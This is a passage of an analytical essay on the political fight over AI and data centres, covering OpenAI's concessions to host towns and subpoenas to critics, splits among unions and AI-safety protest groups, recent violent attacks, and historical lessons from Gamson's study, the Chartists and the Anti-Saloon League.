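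Slaiman is right that people who object to data centres use them every day. But his examples, Instagram and online banking, worked before the current building boom, so they justify having data centres better than they justify building so many more. Turner's problem is that he is asking electricians to give up wages now to prevent losses that may fall on office workers later. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, gave a common answer to such requests when he told Levy that if his union stayed away, "the data centers would still be getting built".

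McManus's argument probably holds for a boycott. He says his members work on more than 90 per cent of American data centre projects, but a contractors' association estimates that only about a third of the workforce belongs to a union, so developers could hire non-union workers instead. A legal moratorium, however, would stop non-union contractors too. His argument therefore explains why his members take the work, but not why construction unions campaign against moratoriums.

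### Offers to the towns

OpenAI published its most detailed offer to host communities on 5 November 2026, two days after data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballots. OpenAI says it was already preparing the pledges (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). But its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, presented them as a response to the voters.

The company promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, repeating a commitment it made in January. It added financial guarantees to protect other customers if it delays or cancels a project, and said it would use less power when demand on the grid is high. It will publish construction plans and noise forecasts before building starts, report its water and electricity use, and give residents a local contact. It will also stop making officials sign non-disclosure agreements as a condition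 of talks, except to protect security, trade secrets and other sensitive information.

Companies also give money to some places. Sataua (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* that OpenAI has committed $80 million beyond its taxes to Effingham County, Georgia. That includes $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 pupils, or about $340 each.

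These are substantial concessions to people who worry mainly about bills and secrecy, but they give less to people who don't want the building at all. OpenAI offers residents a say in how it builds future sites, while AFSCME's resolution asks for a say in "whether and under what terms" anyone builds them. The offer covers sites that OpenAI owns and operates, which might leave out some that other companies develop for it, as Related Digital is doing in Michigan. It also makes no promises about what the models running at those sites will do.

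OpenAI also wants to call its data centres "compute campuses". Allen Adamson, a brand strategist, told Sataua, "You can't rename your way out of a problem." The company's request for new laws may matter more. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, OpenAI wants lawmakers to make developers pay for their own electricity and to limit non-disclosure agreements. A law would bind OpenAI's competitors and be harder for OpenAI to abandon than a pledge. The company also asks for incentives for AI firms that cut their power use at peak times, so somebody else would pay for part of what it promises.

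### Pressure on critics

Companies can also make it harder to oppose them. Industry super PACs do this to politicians, and in 2025 some of OpenAI's critics thought the company was doing it to them. OpenAI served subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) on at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation.

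One recipient of OpenAI's subpoenas was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, who was working on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes a post in which Calvin says a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted, among other things, all his private communications about the bill. Encode received a separate subpoena.

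OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had sided with Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor had ties to its critics. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that sending a deputy to serve subpoenas was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how it fit with other standards.

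This explanation accounts well for the questions about who funded Encode, but less well for the demand for everything Calvin had written privately about a state bill, unless OpenAI suspected that a competitor was behind the bill too. Whatever the motive, a small non-profit has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond. Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena for a while, but he says he did so to avoid distracting from SB 53, which the governor then signed. Such pressure can also bring opponents together, since it gave at least seven organisations a shared complaint.

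### Are these just ordinary bargains?

The companies and construction unions have a good case that nobody is being bought. A union exists to get its members work on good terms, and a council is supposed to get something for its town. A household that complains about its electricity bill gets what it wanted if a company agrees to protect it. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Levy that communities should ask for what they need, such as changes to a project's plans or money for schools, instead of just saying no: "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get." The industry adds that towns that refuse will lose tax revenue.

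"Co-optation" can also be a misleading word for what happened with the electricians, since it suggests that the companies lured them away from the opposition. The OpenAI partnership strengthened an alliance that construction work had already created. In January 2026, two months before the partnership, an ironworkers' leader in Hobart, Indiana, was already praising the city council as "the adults in the room" over an Amazon data centre.

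A bargain can be judged partly by whether it eases the problem people complained about. If OpenAI's promise on electricity works, household bills near its sites should rise no faster than bills in similar places without a data centre. Its promised annual reports could help researchers check this if outsiders can verify the figures. A contract that lets a county recover its money if a company breaks its promise is also worth more than the same promise in a press release.

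Where a company offers generous terms is also evidence of its motive. A company that wants to address grievances should protect residents' utility bills in counties with little opposition as well as in those where the vote is close. If the generous terms go mainly to places with close votes, and shrink after approval, the company is probably paying only to divide its opponents. OpenAI plans to publish a separate agreement for each site, which will make such comparisons possible.

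The recipients' behaviour is also evidence. A union that wins jobs on one project and then stays neutral has made a bargain for its members. If it goes on to fight rules that would protect other people from higher bills, it is helping to defeat its former or potential allies, even if it sincerely fears losing work. The unions' campaigns in Illinois and Virginia look more like the second case, though neither campaign is evidence that a company asked for it.

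Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a broader bargain, arguing that public anger puts construction unions in a strong position to make demands about safety, job protection and profit-sharing. That position may not last. At one site in Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs during a six-year build ending in 2032, but only 2,500 long-term ones. NABTU's announcements of its partnership and of the Michigan agreement promise training, safety and union work, but do not mention the jobs that AI might replace.

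## Why do allied groups compete and split?

An opposition can also split even if the companies do nothing to divide it. Groups that agree about policy still need members, donations and press coverage, and they often look for them in the same places.

In *Social Movement Industries* (1980), the sociologists Mayer Zald and John McCarthy compared the organisations working for one cause to the firms in an industry. Two groups that write to the same donors have to give those donors a reason to choose between them. One group might present itself as more radical, more respectable or closer to ordinary people than the other. Its leaders then have a reason to keep that difference visible, even if it matters little to the cause. A merger would save on rent, but somebody would lose a job, and members who had joined because of the difference might leave.

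Zald and McCarthy expected groups to compete most when money was short and when they demanded a lot from each member. Heavy demands increase competition because someone can easily pay subscriptions to three organisations but can't give every weekend to more than one.

Staggenborg found similar pressures inside coalitions in her 1986 study of the abortion-rights movement. Once the threat or opportunity that united them had passed, organisations focused again on their own survival, and the differences of belief they had put aside became harder to ignore. A group that spends a year on a joint campaign may also have little to show its own donors. Coalitions were more likely to last through quiet periods if they had their own money and staff, or asked little of their members.

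The way a group makes decisions can also split it. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman criticised women's groups that claimed to have no leaders. She thought they all had leaders, usually a circle of friends who talked between meetings. Newcomers could not tell who had made a decision, and members could not vote out leaders they had never elected. Journalists who wanted a spokeswoman picked one, and other members resented her for speaking on their behalf. Freeman thought these groups were good at getting women to talk about their lives but bad at getting things done. She recommended giving named people specific tasks, holding them to account and rotating the jobs.

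Many groups without official leaders decide by consensus, which usually means any participant can block a proposal. This protects minorities, and people may work harder for a decision they have accepted. But consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows. Suppose each of 50 branches has a 2 per cent chance of finding a proposal intolerable, and the branches decide independently. The chance that none blocks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. If the group hasn't agreed by a deadline, somebody has to decide without its consent.

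### The Clamshell Alliance

The Clamshell Alliance faced this problem. New England activists founded it in 1976 to stop a nuclear power station in Seabrook, New Hampshire. Members joined affinity groups of roughly 10 to 20 people, who trained together in nonviolence and looked after each other at protests. Each group sent a spokesperson to larger meetings, which made decisions by consensus. In August 1976, police arrested 18 people at a first occupation of the site and about 180 at a second.

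On 30 April 1977 some 2,000 people walked onto the construction site and camped there. The next day police began arresting them, 1,414 in all. Many refused to pay bail, so the state had to hold hundreds of protesters in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks, at considerable expense and with reporters watching. The affinity groups kept meeting inside the armouries. Activists elsewhere, including the Abalone Alliance, which opposed a nuclear plant in California, copied the Clamshell's methods.

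The next occupation was harder to agree on, because protesters would now have to cut through a fence. Some members, many of them in Boston, thought that cutting a fence hurt nobody and was minor compared with the danger of the reactor. Others thought it broke the Alliance's promise of nonviolence and would give the police an excuse to attack. They also worried about losing local residents, whose support and land the protesters needed. Both sides had the same policy goal, which was to stop the Seabrook reactor.

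The Alliance planned to occupy the site again in June 1978. Shortly beforehand, New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, offered to let it hold a legal rally on part of the site if everyone left afterwards. Many local members wanted to accept. There was too little time to get every affinity group's consent, so the coordinating committee accepted the offer without it. Up to 20,000 people came, far more than had occupied the site the year before. But many of those who had prepared for an occupation felt that a few leaders had cancelled it, even though the Alliance officially had no leaders.

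Supporters of fence-cutting formed a separate group, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. In October 1979 they tried to occupy the site, and police drove them back with tear gas and clubs. Another attempt in May 1980 also failed, and the Clamshell never regained the influence it had in 1977. The plant's main owner cancelled the second of two planned reactors in 1984 and went bankrupt in 1988, but the first reactor began commercial operation in 1990.

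In 1979, while the dispute was still going on, Steven Barkan wrote that small groups and consensus helped the anti-nuclear movement win people's commitment but made it harder to settle on a strategy. In *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986), Gary Downey argued that equality was part of how the Alliance's members understood themselves. On this view, they could not drop consensus simply because it had become inconvenient. A majority vote would have settled whether to cut the fence, but might not have kept the Alliance together. If 60 per cent had voted to cut it, the other 40 per cent would still have thought they were being asked to take part in violence. When the sociologist William Gamson compared American protest groups, he found that such splits tended to go with failure.

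### Does a radical flank help or harm the moderates?

The Clamshell's moderates had reason to fear for their reputation. But a movement's radical flank, the part with more disruptive tactics or more extreme demands, can sometimes make the rest of the movement more popular.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the description of the other group varied. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical demands. Compared with a group that used radical tactics, the moderate group seemed less radical, and people identified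 with it more.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London by climbing the gantries above it. The researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Overall support for climate policies did not change noticeably. A United Nations climate summit opened in the same week, so the protests may not explain the whole increase.

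The experiments give better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled what people read, while the survey has the more realistic setting. Their results are compatible with earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020), in which extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movement using them. A driver delayed by a Just Stop Oil protest on the M25 can dislike the group and think slightly better of Friends of the Earth, without changing their opinion about oil.

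Donors may respond in a similar way. Herbert Haines (1984) found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as militant ones became prominent during the 1960s. A militant competitor can therefore embarrass a moderate group and still help it raise money. But the contrast helps only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

That is a problem for PauseAI, because it is easy to confuse with Stop AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI in 2024. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they shared an interest in civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, described a less friendly separation, telling Goldman "I kicked them out" (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

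Both groups wanted to stop companies building AI that people could not control, so the split was over tactics, as at Seabrook. But PauseAI has stricter limits than the Clamshell, whose members were arguing about which laws to break. PauseAI's organisers will not break any laws, and they count property damage as violence.

Stop AI then set itself apart from allied groups through confrontational protests. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That month another protester jumped on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. In April a protester shouted at an event with Bengio, who shares many of Stop AI's fears. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* contrasts these tactics with those of ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations and has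 persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

This variety is partly useful, because people who are willing to go to jail, people who would rather march and people who prefer writing to an MP can each find a suitable group. But there are now many groups to choose from. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) records the launch of Pull the Plug, HumansFirst and QuitGPT (a boycott of ChatGPT) within a few months. These groups do not all seek the same supporters, but they need coverage from some of the same journalists.

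Groups also struggle to keep a distinct identity. PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations with different leaders, but a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought that only a change of name could stop them from sharing a reputation. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI, but Transformer notes that PauseAI organised a protest in 2024 with a man whom Stop AI later accused of threatening AI companies.

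### Violence and the groups' response

Those accusations followed an internal dispute at Stop AI in November 2025. Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, and reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI denounced his behaviour and warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025, while UnHerd says Reichstadter left that August amid internal disputes.

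On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn it down. The federal complaint alleges that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*). In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

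Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre in his district. A note left under the doormat read "No Data Centers", according to *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he had come to warn someone. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that the encounter ended without violence or an arrest, but that police responded to several other threats against the two companies' staff. In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*).

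In Europe, anarchist groups have attacked equipment more often than people. They set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre at Meudon, France, in November 2025. An attack on cables in Berlin in January cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The network that claimed the Berlin attack had been active since 2011, before PauseAI existed. Lubrano (2026) concludes in *War Against Technology* that these incidents and the American ones were not a coordinated campaign, although the attackers were converging on similar targets.

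PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server, none of which, PauseAI said, contained an explicit call to violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack. A strict rule against such talk protects a forum, but it can also leave organisers unaware of what the person does next.

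Critics think the groups are responsible for more than what they allow on their servers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Weiss-Blatt's argument is plausible, because someone who believes that a company will soon kill everyone could decide that attacking its chief executive is justified. But an association doesn't establish that the fear comes first, and supporting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. The warnings could also be true even if they risk radicalising someone.

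Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Lubrano also recommends engaging with peaceful critics, since treating them as extremists could confirm the extremists' story about a controlling elite. Neither has proof that protest diverts potential attackers, but closing legal groups would not remove the fear that led people to join.

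AI safety organisations have sometimes acted against their own staff. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman as its director of public engagement, but quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. The radical flank experiments suggest why such distance matters. The groups in those experiments were separate, whereas reporters connected the man accused of attacking Altman's home with PauseAI's own server. PauseAI is unlikely to look more moderate by comparison with someone whom people take for a supporter.

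### Are wealthy donors manufacturing the protests?

The protesters' opponents also accuse them of working for wealthy donors. Wang (2026), in the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION*, alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies, research non-profits and advocacy groups. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, applies the charge to a small September march past OpenAI and Anthropic.

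Part of the charge is correct. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman, and HumansFirst grew out of the Center for AI Safety. Some of the journalism about these groups has the same backers. Transformer discloses that the institute funds its publisher, Tarbell, and that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, also the main funder of AI safety work. Readers could reasonably want to know this before relying on Transformer's guide to the protesters.

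But paying an organiser's salary is different from inventing the protesters' opinions. Outside money is an ordinary part of building a movement, as McCarthy and Zald argued in the 1970s. Few people turned up outside Dreamforce and OpenAI in San Francisco in the autumn, which makes it less likely that donors were buying crowds. The charge fits local data centre campaigns even less well. Bart Snyder, for example, paid for his own. Groups in the supposed network also quarrel with one another. Stop AI has disrupted an effective altruism event, and ControlAI has published more than 500 words of criticism of Coefficient Giving, which it calls by its former name, Open Philanthropy.

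*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines the critics of AI safety advocates. Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sort them into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future. Others had no known ties to the industry.

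These results show that people with an interest in avoiding regulation spread the charge, but that doesn't make it false. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because Coxon's announcement reached a huge audience and would have provoked replies anyway. Johnston concedes that many AI safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

A group can depend less on wealthy donors by collecting small donations from many people, as Humans in Control is trying to do. It also accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies, though not from founders or top executives, so a well-paid engineer at OpenAI could still make a large donation.

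## Do movements with one demand do better than movements with many?

A group with one demand has fewer policies to quarrel over, and its opponent can easily see what would satisfy it. A group with many demands can recruit more kinds of people, and it still has something to campaign for after it wins or loses on one of them. The sociologist William Gamson compared the two in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975).

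### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. Each group was trying to organise people who had not yet organised politically, and had an opponent from outside that population. He chose the groups at random from hundreds of candidates, which helps avoid favouring successful movements because people are more likely to remember them.

He judged success by whether the opponent came to accept the group as a legitimate spokesman for its people, and by whether those people gained new advantages. According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a sociology course text, 58 per cent of the groups won acceptance, advantages or both. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, reports that 49 per cent won most or all of the advantages they sought. The difference is about five groups, which won acceptance but little else.

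Among 53 groups studied, those with a single demand succeeded more often than those with several. Forty-three per cent of the groups formally split, and those that did were less likely to succeed. Having several demands could have contributed to the splits, since each extra demand gives members something else to disagree about. But failure probably caused some of the splits, because people who are losing tend to argue about who is to blame.

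The scoring may also favour groups that ask for less. If success means getting most of what a group asked for, a group that wins four of its ten demands has failed and a group that wins its only demand has succeeded, even though the first may have changed more. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews other problems that critics raised. For example, trade unions made up a large part of the sample, and one group's success could depend on what happened to another.

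Gamson printed his data in the book, so other researchers could test his conclusions. He had mostly looked at one characteristic at a time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of characteristics that go together. Revolutionaries, for instance, usually have many demands and also want to remove the people in charge. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used statistical methods that consider several characteristics at once. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) summarises their results in order of importance. Whether a group wanted to replace its opponent or only change what the opponent did mattered most, followed by the number of alliances, the absence of splits, specific and limited goals, and willingness to penalise the opponent.

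Narrow goals therefore still helped, but they ranked fourth. Alliances ranked high, so Gamson should not be read as advising groups to work alone, since a group with one demand can still have many partners.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone made a more fundamental criticism in 1980, when he found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether a group succeeded. The timing of the successes fitted a model in which chance decides each year whether a group wins, and he thought that national crises mattered far more than anything the groups did. If a group had a 5 per cent chance of winning each year, for example, its chance of having won would be about 23 per cent after five years and 64 per cent after twenty. On this view, the best thing an organisation can do is survive until a crisis comes.

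Gamson disputed this, and the argument continued for years. In 1992 another team analysed three versions of the data, one of which included changes Goldstone had suggested. They still found that groups were less likely to win new advantages if they split or tried to displace their opponents. These two findings have held up best. The advantage of having a single demand is less certain, and probably arises partly because revolutionaries seldom have only one. The samples are also small. In a comparison of 26 groups with 27, three more or fewer successes in either set would change its success rate by about 11 percentage points.

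### Cheap bread and the vote

Two British movements of the 1830s and 1840s allow a closer comparison, since they faced the same Parliament at the same time. Merchants and manufacturers formed the Anti-Corn Law League in Manchester in 1839 to get Parliament to repeal the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports and so kept bread expensive and supported landowners' rents. The Chartists took their name from the People's Charter of 1838, which made six demands: a vote for every man, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs, and no property qualification for becoming one.

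| | Anti-Corn Law League | Chartists |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Total and immediate repeal of the Corn Laws | Six changes to how people elected Parliament |
| Funds | Appeals for £50,000, then £100,000, then £250,000, with large gifts from manufacturers | Small subscriptions, collections and newspaper sales |
| Supporters | Largely middle class, many with the vote | Largely workers, few with the vote; about 3.3 million signatures in 1842 |
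| Outcome | Parliament voted for repeal in 1846 | The Commons rejected the petitions of 1839 and 1842; the movement faded after a third in 1848 |

The League spent its money on reaching voters. It posted some nine million tracts in 1843 alone, using the new penny post. Its agents also went through the electoral registers, adding supporters and challenging the entries of opponents, and it encouraged sympathisers to buy small plots of land that gave them a vote in county elections. The Chartists had far more supporters. Their 1842 petition carried roughly three times as many signatures as Britain had voters, but the Commons refused by 287 votes to 49 even to hear the petitioners.

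The League had richer backers than the Chartists and supporters who could vote, so its single demand may not explain its success. That demand was also easier to grant. Repeal would cost landowners money but leave the same sort of people running Parliament, while the Charter would have let the poor vote them out. In Gamson's terms, the Chartists sought to displace their opponents, and this probably hurt them more than the number of their demands.

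The history of the secret ballot supports this reading. The MP George Grote repeatedly proposed it in the Commons during the 1830s, by itself and in respectable language. He lost every time, and Britain did not adopt it until 1872. A movement that had dropped the other five points might therefore have waited just as long.

The six points were also more alike than they look, since all of them concerned Parliament. People wanted them for different reasons. The preacher Joseph Rayner Stephens called the vote "a knife and fork question", and other Chartists hoped that a new Parliament would abolish the workhouses or shorten the factory day. In 1842 Joseph Sturge, a Quaker corn merchant who supported the League, tried to unite middle-class reformers with the Chartists. Both sides accepted all six points, but at a conference in Birmingham that December, Sturge's allies wanted to put them in a new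 bill with a different name because the Charter's reputation frightened their friends. The Chartists refused to give up the name, and the alliance collapsed.

Even the Anti-Corn Law League, which had money and a single demand, kept losing for years. In June 1845 the Commons rejected repeal by 254 votes to 122. That autumn, blight destroyed much of the Irish potato crop, and the Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, who had been losing faith in the Corn Laws, decided to repeal them. In May 1846 the same House of Commons passed his bill by 327 votes to 229, though about two-thirds of his own party opposed it.

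This looks much like Goldstone's model, because a crisis came and a group that had lasted long enough got what it wanted. But the League had spent seven years making total repeal the obvious alternative to the existing law, so Peel did not have to invent a remedy during a famine. A narrow demand may help most when a government wants to act quickly and needs something it can put in a bill.

### The Anti-Saloon League

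The Anti-Saloon League took the single demand further than any other American organisation. Howard Hyde Russell, a Congregational minister, founded it in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893 to fight the liquor trade and do nothing else. It went national two years later. Its supporters could disagree about tariffs, railways or anything else without the League needing to take a position.

The Anti-Saloon League relied on Protestant churches, especially Methodist, Baptist, Presbyterian and Congregationalist. League speakers took over Sunday services, described the harm saloons did, and passed round cards on which people pledged a small sum each month. This largely solved the free-rider problem, since it is harder to ignore a cause when the neighbours are filling in their cards. The church network also limited the League's reach. Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League* notes that the League made little progress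 in the larger cities or among Catholics, Jews, Episcopalians and German Lutherans.

The pledges paid for full-time staff. Each state had a superintendent, who answered to the League's leaders rather than its members and supervised lawyers, lobbyists and speakers. The League ran its own printing works in Westerville, Ohio. This structure was nearly the opposite of the Clamshell Alliance's, and it must have frustrated people who liked to debate strategy.

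Gamson's data give some support to the League's way of organising. *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024), a student essay that takes its figures from his book, reports that 75 per cent of groups that were both centralised and bureaucratic won policy change, compared with 15 per cent of groups that were neither. But *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that a 1981 reanalysis found these features helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. The course text suggests that these features help because an opponent can negotiate more easily with a group that has an identifiable leader.

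The Anti-Saloon League endorsed whichever candidate would vote against the saloon, regardless of party, and cared little about candidates' private habits. It accepted Warren Harding as a senator, though he liked whiskey, because he voted for Prohibition.

In 1905, the Anti-Saloon League campaigned against Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had insisted on weakening a bill it wanted. The League asked churchgoing Republicans to vote for his Democratic opponent, John Pattison, who opposed the saloon. Herrick had won his first election by more than 100,000 votes, but he lost this one, even though the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor won on the same day. Voters were also angry with a Republican party boss in Cincinnati, so the League was not solely responsible for Herrick's defeat. Other politicians still gave it much of the credit, which was nearly as useful to the League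 as being solely responsible.

Ignoring every other issue had a moral drawback, because an organisation that judges politicians only by their votes on liquor has no reason to turn away allies who appeal to racism. Georgia adopted statewide prohibition in 1907, a year after white mobs killed Black residents of Atlanta, and some campaigners there had openly appealed to white fears of Black drinkers.

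### How a small bloc decides an election

The League never needed a majority of voters to agree with it. Suppose the "wet" candidate, who wants to keep the saloons, would beat the "dry" one by 5,200 votes to 4,800. If 201 of the wet candidate's supporters switch sides, the dry candidate wins by 5,001 to 4,999. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because it takes one from the wet candidate and gives it to the dry one. If supporters stayed home instead of switching, it would take 401 of them to change the result.

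In practice, the people who care most about saloons will start out on both sides. If 500 voters put the issue above everything else and normally split 52 to 48, like the district, the wet candidate starts with 260 of them. If all 260 switch, the dry candidate wins by 5,060 to 4,940. The dry candidate could win this way even if just under 4 per cent of the district's voters put saloons first.

Now suppose the same 500 people vote for a separate Prohibition Party. The wet candidate still gets 4,940 votes, but the dry one falls to 4,560 and loses. The bloc has given up its influence over the result to vote for exactly what it believes in.

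The method depends on close elections. If the wet candidate has a share *p* of the vote, an evenly spread bloc has to be larger than (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*) of the electorate. When the wet candidate leads 60 to 40, that is nearly 17 per cent of the electorate, which few causes can supply. A wet bloc of the same size would cancel out the dry one, and brewers and German-American societies tried to organise one. Politicians also have to believe the threat. A wet candidate who knows that most of the 260 would never vote for the other party can safely ignore them.

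A believable threat to switch votes can work without anyone switching. A candidate who expects to lose 260 votes may promise to vote dry, and if both candidates promise, the bloc has won before the polls open. Other voters may dislike the promise, but they probably won't change their vote over it if they care more about taxes or jobs.

### Town by town

Opponents of alcohol had already sought statewide bans in the 1880s, when they forced a series of referendums on adding prohibition to state constitutions and lost most of them. Some victories did not last. Rhode Island, for example, adopted a ban in 1886 and repealed it in 1889. In *Pathways to Prohibition*, the political scientist Ann-Marie Szymanski argues that the movement later succeeded because it kept its radical aim but pursued it through moderate local steps.

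The main step was local option, a state law that let each town, township or county vote on whether to ban saloons. A legislator could support it without favouring prohibition, by saying that people should decide for themselves. Campaigners then had a local vote they could win, and they gained practice, volunteers and a list of supporters. If a town banned saloons but its drinkers walked to the next one, residents had a reason to ask for a county-wide ban. After enough counties had voted, the League asked for a statewide ban.

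This sequence can give a minority of voters more influence over the legislature. In a hypothetical state with five counties of equal size, where the dry share of the vote is 65, 60, 55, 35 and 25 per cent, the dry side loses a statewide referendum by 52 to 48. With local option it wins in three of the five counties. If each county elects the same number of legislators, three-fifths of them will then know that their county voted dry.

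Illinois followed the early part of this path. The League worked there from 1900 for a local option law, which passed in 1907. By 1910, according to Citizendium, 40 of the state's 102 counties were dry, along with more than a thousand townships and precincts, some of them in Protestant areas near Chicago. Chicago stayed wet, and local votes could not change that. But in January 1919 Illinois ratified the national ban, through a legislature in which the dry counties had many seats.

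Many committed prohibitionists hated local option. If selling liquor was wrong, they thought, no town should have the right to vote for it, and a law that let one county ban saloons also gave a kind of approval to saloons in the next. A dry county also could not stop people from ordering liquor by mail from a wet state. Local data centre bans have a similar problem, since a developer can move to the next county. The League used this sort of failure to argue for the next law. In 1913 Congress passed the Webb–Kenyon Act over President Taft's veto, prohibiting shipments of liquor into a state in violation of its laws.

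The League began campaigning for a constitutional amendment in 1913. In December 1914 the House of Representatives voted for one by 197 to 190, far short of the two-thirds it needed. By the end of 1916, 23 of the 48 states had statewide prohibition of some kind, and a year later the House passed an amendment by 282 to 128. The states completed ratification in January 1919, and the ban took effect a year later.

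Events outside the League's control also helped. Taxes on alcohol had supplied roughly a third of federal revenue, and the new income tax of 1913 allowed the government to do without them. War with Germany then discredited the brewers, many of whom had German names, and gave Congress a reason to save grain. Without the war, the amendment might have come later or not at all. But the war probably would not have produced such large majorities if towns across the country had not already spent two decades voting themselves dry.

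### Two broader rivals

Prohibitionists founded a national party in 1869, before the Anti-Saloon League existed. The Prohibition Party also demanded votes for women, decades before either major party did, and took positions on subjects such as money and immigration. Its best presidential result was about 270,000 votes in 1892, or just over 2 per cent.

Four years later the party split over the question Gamson would later study. Its "broad gaugers" wanted a platform that included women's suffrage and the free coinage of silver, which indebted farmers hoped would raise prices. The "narrow gaugers" wanted to stick to alcohol. The narrow gaugers won at the convention, the broad gaugers walked out and nominated their own candidate, and the party's vote fell by roughly half. Choosing a single demand can cause a split if a group has already recruited people with a longer list. The Anti-Saloon League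 avoided this by starting with one demand and never adding another.

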